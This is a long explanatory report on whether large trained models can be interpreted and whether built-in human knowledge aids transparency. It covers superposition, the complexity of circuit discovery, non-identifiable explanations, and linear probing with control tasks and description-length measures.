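# Can large learned models be interpreted, and does built-in human knowledge make them more transparent?

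## What was claimed, and what counts as interpreting a model?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. A model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to data. For example, it may take the pixels of a photograph and return the name of a bird, or take a patient's record and return a risk of death. Programmers write the steps of ordinary software and can read them back, but nobody writes the steps of a trained model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

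The gap has practical consequences. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have given asthmatics less care and so made the prediction false. More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, so someone had to find out what the model was relying on.

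Researchers disagree about whether a model has to be designed for this kind of inspection or whether they can work out its mechanisms after training. In 2017 a group at Microsoft Research took the first view.

### The argument of 2017

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, proposed a discipline for helping people who know a subject, but not machine learning, to build models. They make their claim about interpretability at the very end, in a paragraph they introduce as philosophical. It concerns large monolithic systems, meaning single networks trained end to end on inputs and outputs, with no parts whose meaning a person fixed in advance. These systems, with deep learning as the prime example, strike them as "a form of machine learning behaviorism", the idea that a model can acquire complex concepts from a large set of input and output pairs. They grant that the approach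 has produced impressive results in speech, vision and translation. But they write that it struggles where labeled data is scarce, that it may ignore rare cases such as unusual situations on the road, and that large models are hard to interpret. They write that people can overcome these limits by injecting semantic knowledge, which is what a person knows about the meaning of a task, through labels, features and structure. The teacher is the person, or the program standing in for one, who supplies this knowledge.

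The word "behaviorism" comes from academic psychology, which behaviorists dominated in the 1950s and early 1960s. They held that stimulus and response suffice to explain what people do, without considering mental states. Davies and Khakzar (2024) retell this history in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* and also accuse most deep learning research of behaviorism. Simard and colleagues object to how people teach monolithic models and want richer teaching, while Davies and Khakzar want researchers to change how they study models, by examining the insides of ones that already exist.

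Simard and colleagues report no experiment on interpretability and rely instead on an analogy with programming and some anecdotes. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could program the game Tetris within a month, and the engineers were confident. They asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils in the same time, and most of them hedged. Simard and colleagues explain the difference by saying that engineers have learned to break a problem into small pieces. This is a fair argument that decomposition makes building easier, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands the finished product better. They also mention Microsoft services as early successes, but don't measure how well people understand them.

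The claim also doesn't cover every problem. Simard and colleagues exempt those with abundant labeled data, naming computer vision, speech understanding, genomics, click prediction and financial forecasting, where they think powerful algorithms or hardware may be the better strategy. They expect monolithic and taught systems both to have a place, and to combine easily. But they base the exemption on performance. A vision network trained on millions of labeled photographs is as large and shapeless as any other, so on their own account it remains hard to interpret, and they offer no remedy. A related weakness is that they propose one solution to several different problems. An expert's labels could make up for missing data without making the trained model any easier to interpret.

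They count a model as readable if the interfaces between its parts are readable, even if the parts themselves are opaque. Suppose a teacher wants a classifier for web pages about gardening. The teacher might first build smaller classifiers, one for bonsai and one for botanical gardens, and feed their outputs into the main one. Each small classifier may be a black box, but the teacher can still explain what it is for by looking at its labels, its features and its declared relations to other concepts. The teacher can also decide later that botanical gardens do not count as gardening, without relabeling every page. Readable interfaces help only if the bonsai classifier really responds to bonsai, and if the main classifier relies on it for that and nothing else.

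### What is inside a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers. Each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of that list, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. For a layer with input x,

h = f(Wx + b),

where the weights W and the constants b are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The value that one unit computes for a given input is an activation. All the activations of one layer, taken together as the vector h, are that layer's representation of the input. Language models have more elaborate layers, but the vocabulary carries over: in *Conditional probing* (2021) a typical representation is the vector that one layer of the language model BERT computes for a single token, a word or piece of a word.

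The simplest way to get an answer out of a representation is a linear readout. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, s = w·h + c, and a positive s means "yes". The last step of an ordinary classifier is a linear readout, so training pushes the network toward a final representation in which a flat boundary separates the classes.

Simard and colleagues give an example of what a linear readout cannot do. Let A and B each be 0 or 1. No choice of weights on A and B alone can detect when exactly one of them is 1. Adding a third number, C, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1, makes this possible, because A + B − 2C equals 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. A monolithic network has to learn such intermediate numbers in its earlier layers, where they are unnamed, whereas in a taught system a person can supply C and say what it means.

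In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "red wing" or "legal text", and a feature is a quantity that a model computes with. Simard and colleagues define a feature as a concept that assigns each example a number. That definition suits systems in which people choose the features, but a feature learned in training may not match any concept that people have.

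### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton complained that many authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished two notions of interpretability. The first is transparency, which concerns how the model works. The second is post hoc explanation, which is information that someone extracts from a model after training. It need not show how the model works.

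Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. This depends more on size than type, so a compact neural network can be simulatable when a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree is not. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree represents "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". But these meanings can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training can be proved to converge to a unique solution for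 a linear model, but generally not for a deep network.

In these terms, Simard and colleagues promise partial decomposability. The parts have meanings, but the calculations inside them need not, and nobody could simulate the whole model by hand. Lipton also gives a reason to doubt that human-made features always make a model more transparent. In one comparison on clinical data, linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only with heavily engineered features, and with those features the linear models were no longer decomposable.

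Post hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a unit responds to, and similar examples from the training data. For images, a common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. These methods don't change the model's accuracy, but they can mislead. A saliency map may change a lot when a single pixel moves, and tuning explanations until people like them may produce ones that are plausible but false. Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable state a definition and show that the model meets it.

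### Three tests

For the 2017 claim, that means asking whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, and whether it helps a person understand the model.

Presence is the easiest to establish. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a frozen model's representation, and checks how often it is right. If the probe succeeds, the information can be read from the representation, but the model itself may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this the presence-versus-use gap and argues that more careful probing removes some false discoveries without closing it. Philosophers make the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria by Harding under which a pattern of activations represents something only if, among other things, the system uses that information to perform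 its task.

To test whether a model uses an internal value, a researcher can intervene by changing that value on purpose and observing what happens to the output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of such interventions. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) requires the readable components of a model with built-in interpretability to be part of its computation, so that modifying them alters the output. An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.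 Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score calculated without race could yield the same fit.

Finding out whether a person understands the model better requires studying people. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for their own field, where they see growing concern that the work has had little practical effect. They want researchers to judge an interpretability result by the decisions it makes possible and to compare it with simpler methods.

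In the pneumonia case, asthma is trivially present if it is one of the model's inputs. To test whether the model uses it, one would add asthma to an otherwise unchanged record and see whether the predicted risk falls. The test of understanding is whether a doctor who inspects the model notices the error and can do something about it.

### Three positions

Simard and colleagues propose building in human knowledge from the start and accepting that some parts of the model will be opaque. Their approach has successors such as the concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts that a model's predictions must pass through.

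Rudin asks for more, but only for high-stakes decisions such as those in medicine and criminal justice. She argues that people making these decisions should use models that are interpretable in themselves instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same function and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in one case in ten, a judge cannot tell which cases those are.

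She also denies that interpretability has to cost accuracy. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three; for everyone else it predicts no arrest. A machine learning algorithm found these rules by minimising

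(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set to 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin suspects that simple, accurate models exist for many problems, because many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, and a large set of models probably includes a simple one.

That is a conjecture, and her best evidence comes from tables whose columns, such as age and prior offenses, are already human concepts, unlike pixels and raw text. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that no simple model is adequate for many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best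 outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* complains that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, but this is a weaker objection because Rudin herself holds that the definition must vary with the domain.

The remaining position is to train a model without building in human knowledge and inspect it afterwards. Its main research programme is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a trained network into components, describe what each one does, and then check the description. Sharkey and colleagues argue against starting from human concepts because networks often solve problems in ways people would not. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only afterwards, and would probably not have thought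 to build it in.

The programme rests on the belief that trained networks have a mechanistic description a human can understand, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) states openly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* disputes this, arguing that methods applied after training look for interpretable structure that training never created. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, considers it established that networks contain some recoverable structure and that researchers can identify, test and modify at least some of the mechanisms. It leaves open whether techniques that work on narrow behaviors and smaller systems will also work on the largest models.

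## Why would a large learned model be hard to interpret?

Researchers have given at least four reasons why the models that Simard and colleagues criticised might be hard to interpret. A model may have too many parts for anyone to follow. Its features may share the same units, which researchers call superposition. A computer may take too long to find an explanation. Many explanations may also fit the model equally well. Only some of these problems come from size, and building in human knowledge would not solve all of them.

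### The number of parts

Reading every parameter of an eight-billion-parameter language model, at one per second without a break, would take about 250 years, so nobody could simulate the model by hand in Lipton's sense. But a programmer can understand a long program one function at a time, as long as each function makes sense without the rest. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the corresponding property of a network decomposability. A person can describe a decomposable network's activations in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. A large model with this property might still take a long time to read, but nobody would have to keep all of it in mind at once.

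Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, count inputs instead of parameters. They call a model interpretable to a user if the user, after translating the inputs into familiar terms, always reaches the same answer as the model. Checking this case by case requires a table with a row for every possible input. For images of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, regardless of the size of the network.

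The table becomes shorter if a few concepts contain all the information the task needs. With ten yes-or-no concepts, it has 1,024 rows. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a complete check can take fewer steps than going through the full table only if such concepts exist and the user can translate them correctly. This gives some support to Simard and colleagues, who want named parts between input and output. But the shorter table covers only the step from concepts to answer. The step from pixels to concepts still has 10³⁰ possible inputs, so somebody has to trust it or test it on a sample.

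### Superposition

Some units in a network respond to one thing, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Other units respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs, which makes them harder to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues report that units with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because there are more useful features than units, so networks store features as overlapping directions in a representation. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m.

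To see how this works, take three features and a layer with two units, so that the representation h is a point in a plane. Give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores an input as a vector h, the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. It reads feature i back by taking the dot product of wᵢ and h. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h = (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, then h = (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the network recovers the right two features, but at half their original values. If all three are active with value 1, their directions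 cancel, so h = (0, 0) and all three readouts are 0.

This layer stores three features, but neither of its two units stands for a single feature, so a researcher who looked at one unit at a time would find it confusing. The first unit has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. The second has the values 0, 0.87 and −0.87 for features 1, 2 and 3.

The errors matter less when features are rarely active. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 5% of the cases where at least one is. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%.

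Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements by itself. They used artificial data, so they knew what the features were. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress n features into a smaller number m of activations and then restore them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and training chooses these directions. One experiment had five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the trained network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Triangles like the one above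 also appeared in the experiments.

The ReLU is essential here. In a version of the network without it, the training error behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features, while the sum on the right is a penalty for overlap between them. Without a ReLU it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. With one, negative overlaps, such as the −0.5 in the triangle, cost nothing as long as only one feature is active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same model with equally important features, also describes an intermediate state in which directions overlap and the network still drops some features.

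These experiments show that superposition can happen, but researchers still disagree about how much it explains in real networks. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to those networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models, because that requires knowing which features the model has learned.

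A network with superposition can still contain readable mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats each column of W in this toy model as a separate mechanism, since the network uses a column only when its feature is active, and deleting the others makes little difference to the output. Finding these mechanisms requires looking for directions instead of individual units.

### The cost of finding an explanation

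If a model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, or the smallest set of facts that was enough to determine it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how much computation it takes to answer such questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output: linear models, decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees) and multilayer networks with ReLUs.

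A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For NP-complete problems, checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The same holds for coNP-complete problems, except that checking a counterexample is quick. Computer scientists believe the hardest problems in the classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still.

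| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these given inputs enough to settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs left open, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

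For a linear model, finding the fewest inputs to flip to change the answer is easy. One can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would push the score toward the other answer, then flip them in that order until the answer changes. This doesn't work for a multilayer network, because the effect of flipping one input depends on the others. A multilayer network can also compute any logical formula. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Questions about networks therefore include questions about formulas, and many of those questions are known to be hard.

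The results fit the common view that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't show which of the two simpler kinds is easier. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for a decision tree, and exact counting is #P-complete for a linear model. A fast method can approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer network. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same advantage for the simpler models when the question is how much of the input could change without changing the decision.

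Simple models can lose this advantage, however. A user may only want explanations that hold for realistic inputs, and may use a multilayer network to decide which inputs are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that explaining the simple model then becomes as hard as explaining a multilayer network.

Similar results hold for mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of a network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the search for circuits, which are sets of connected units that account for some behavior. A sufficient circuit, run alone, gives the same output as the whole network. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work for every possible input. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output for a given input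 is also NP-complete.

The same goes for patching, in which researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Patching is an alternative to setting activations to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that zeroing can push a model far outside its normal operation and cause effects unrelated to the zeroed component's role.

Networks with few layers can still be hard to interpret. The proofs by Barceló and colleagues hold for networks with only a few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a smallest sufficient set of inputs is hard even with one hidden layer. But Barceló and colleagues also prove that, with some restrictions on the weights and a further assumption about complexity classes, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

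All of these results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks that encode difficult logical problems, and training may never produce such networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against this. They mention that current search methods often disagree or return unfaithful circuits. This evidence is only indirect, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

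Accepting approximate answers only partly removes the problem. Adolfi and colleagues prove that for many of these questions no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, and they also rule out several kinds of method that would be right most of the time. But their definitions require the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, and they leave to future work whether the search becomes easier if the output only has to be close. This matters because practical methods already accept output that is only close. One of them, by Conmy and colleagues, removes components one at a time as long as the behavior changes little.

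Some less ambitious questions can be answered quickly. Researchers can find the units that respond to one set of examples and not to another. They can also find a circuit that is sufficient for a given input and identify one unit it needs, although the circuit may contain many units it doesn't need. Such a circuit is useful to someone who wants to change the model's answer for that input. But it may not work on other inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues think this is partly why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail elsewhere.

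### More than one explanation

Earlier, a model had to detect when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network with two hidden units can do this in more than one way:

- Network 1: h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.
- Network 2: h₁ = ReLU(A − B), h₂ = ReLU(B − A), output = h₁ + h₂.

Two networks can use different methods to detect when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Network 1 counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both are present. Network 2 has one unit for "A without B" and another for "B without A". Both give the right answer for all four input combinations, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. Larger models can differ in the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites earlier work in which equally accurate models had different internal mechanisms and gave contradictory explanations for the same input. An explanation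 of one trained model may therefore be wrong for another model trained by the same procedure.

A single network can have several explanations too. In Network 1, h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one of A and B is 1, so it computes "A or B". Since the output equals (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, one can say the network computes "A or B" and subtracts "A and B". One can equally say it counts the ones and corrects the count. Both descriptions correctly predict the output when someone changes the values they name.

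Layers without a ReLU or a similar nonlinearity can represent the same information in even more ways. Elhage and colleagues note that one can multiply a representation by an invertible matrix and undo this in the weights that follow, which changes the activations but not the model's outputs.

The two descriptions of Network 1 can be translated into each other, but other explanations conflict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) as claiming that explanations taken from a trained model are not identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one of them. Even in a small network, different circuits can reproduce the same behavior, and different algorithms can match the internal computation perfectly when researchers intervene on it. A single algorithm can also match several parts of the representation equally well. All of these explanations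 pass the usual tests, although they differ on how the network works.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital that wants to correct the asthma error needs an explanation that predicts what a change to the model will do, and several explanations may do this well enough. The problem is more serious for someone who wants to know what the model will do in untested situations, because explanations that agree on all the tests so far may disagree there.

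Even if Rudin is right that a large set of equally accurate models probably includes a simple one, training for accuracy alone does not favor the simple model over the others, so somebody has to choose it.

### Size and training for prediction

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token in a text. For a text of N tokens, training tries to reduce

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

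which depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the right tokens. Any two models with the same probabilities get the same score, whatever happens inside them, just as Networks 1 and 2 would get the same score on their task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this to be the root of the problem: nothing in ordinary training asks for parts that a person can understand, so there is no reason to expect them. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a group that builds a rival kind of model with named concepts, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

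Training doesn't guarantee that a model will have readable parts, but they can still appear as a by-product. InceptionV1 developed curve detectors even though its training objective didn't call for them. In the toy experiments, when features were active most of the time, networks represented each of the most important features in its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues also think that a ReLU makes features more likely to line up with units, because it acts on each unit separately. So one has to examine the model itself, not just its training objective, to tell whether it has readable parts.

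A larger model takes longer to read. Size also makes the complexity results a practical obstacle, even for shallow networks. A network with 10 hidden units has 1,024 possible sets of units, which a computer can try one by one, but a network with 100 has about 10³⁰, which is too many to try.

Superposition and conflicting explanations don't require a large model, since both occur in networks with a handful of units. A larger network doesn't necessarily have less superposition, even though it has more room. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with far more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the networks learned. More dimensions would reduce superposition only once a network had run out of useful features to add.

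A smaller model trained in the same way could therefore still be hard to interpret. Human knowledge can help with the part of the problem that comes from training, because it changes what training rewards. Suppose a teacher also supplies C, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1, and training penalises a network if a linear readout of its hidden units gets C wrong. Network 1 passes because its second unit is exactly C. Network 2 fails because both of its hidden units are zero whether A and B are both 0 or both 1.

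## What can a probe read from a large model?

A teacher can also supply knowledge after training, without changing the model, by using labeled examples of a concept to check whether the network's activations distinguish them from other examples. The usual tool is a linear probe, which tries to detect the concept from a single weighted sum of the activations. Fitting a probe is quick even for a very large model, because it doesn't require the search through sets of units that makes circuits hard to find.

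### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish legal text from other text. She collects texts and gives each a label y, which is 1 for legal text and 0 for anything else. Then she runs the model on each text and records the activations at one layer. The layer produces a vector for every token, so she either picks one token, such as the last, or averages over all of them. Each text now has a vector h and a label. The probe computes

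p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The sigmoid turns the score of a linear readout into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, and leaves the language model's own parameters alone. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out texts, which played no part in fitting it.

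Here is an example with a layer of only two units and a probe with w = (2, −2) and b = 0:

| Training text | h | Label | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Statute | (4, 3) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Recipe | (1, 2) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Match report | (3, 4) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

Neither unit alone separates the two kinds of text. The first unit is 2 and 4 for the legal texts and 1 and 3 for the others, so no cut-off works. But the first unit minus the second is always 1 for legal text and −1 for the rest. If w starts at (0, 0), the first training step adds the vectors of the legal texts and subtracts the others, which gives a multiple of (1, −1), the direction that separates them. Later steps only make w longer, and in practice a penalty on large weights stops this growth.

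Held-out texts are harder for the probe to classify. A lease with h = (3, 1.5) gets a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95, so the probe correctly calls it legal. A newspaper column about a trial, with h = (2.5, 2), gets a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the probe wrongly calls it legal too. It may have learned to detect courtroom vocabulary instead of legal text.

The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,096 weights and a constant.

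Some concepts don't lie along one direction. For instance, detecting when exactly one of A and B is 1 requires their product as well as A and B themselves. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add such products to a linear probe that detects harmful prompts. They train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add products of two activations, then of three, and so on. At test time, they compute the extra terms only if the earlier ones leave the answer uncertain. They tested four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. On some of them, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt.

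### Why high accuracy can mislead

If only one text in ten is a legal text, a probe for legal texts that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of the concept higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe can also learn a task by itself. If a representation still contains the whole input, a flexible probe with enough training data can learn to compute almost anything from it. The probe can then reach high accuracy even if the model never learned the task.

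To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes' accuracy on a real language task with their accuracy on a control task whose labels have nothing to do with language. For the real task, they trained probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

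| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned almost all the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, mostly didn't help.

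Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. They also tested a linear probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. Its accuracy was 96.3%, close to that on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6, so it seems to have relied more on word identity. Accuracy alone may therefore understate what the second layer learned about grammar from context.

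Critics question whether random tags are the right comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must always have the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on the random tags, which made it the worst of the compared probes by selectivity, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper suggests that a representation can make even a random task easier, so a high score on the control task doesn't always come from the probe itself.

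Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.18 bits for p = 0.88. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get him one.

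One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. Both sides train a probe on the blocks sent so far and use it to encode the next one. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks. Take 300 yes-or-no labels in three blocks of 100. The first block costs 100 bits. If the probe then gives every later label a probability of 0.95, the other two blocks cost about 7 bits each, and the total is about 115. If the labels are random and don't carry over to new examples, each block costs about 100 bits and the total is about 300.

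Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They used another version of the code as well, which counts the cost of the probe's weights directly and gave these lengths:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| First layer above them | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
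| Second layer above them | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a longer code for them. On the next layer, the accuracies differed by less than 6 points, while the code for the random tags was more than five times as long. This version of the code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On that layer, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Across ten probe designs tested on the word vectors, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight, while code length led to the right one in all ten.

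Differences in code length aren't always large, however. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. On the first layer, a probe for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained model and 95.7% with the random copy, with code lengths of 209 and 273 kilobits. The random copy still did far better than the word vectors alone, which had a code length of 483 kilobits. Even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words, so finding a concept in a layer doesn't show that the network learned it.

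Researchers apply similar controls to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether a representation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Representations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among representations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they had detected more than position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure.

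### Presence and use

These controls help show that the information is present in the model, but even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses it. In the example with two units, suppose the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂. Changing the contract's representation from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes the probe's output from 0.88 to 0.12, but the sum is 3 in both cases, so nothing later in the model changes. If the next layer uses h₁ alone, the same change reduces its input from 2 to 1. The probe and its accuracy are identical in both models, and only the intervention distinguishes them.

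Instead of flipping a concept, a researcher can remove it. One simple way is to subtract the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w.

With w = (2, −2), the contract and the recipe both become (1.5, 1.5), and the statute and the match report both become (3.5, 3.5). The probe now returns 0.5 for all four texts, and no other probe could separate the legal texts from the non-legal ones. If the model still performs its task as well as before, it can do the task without that distinction.

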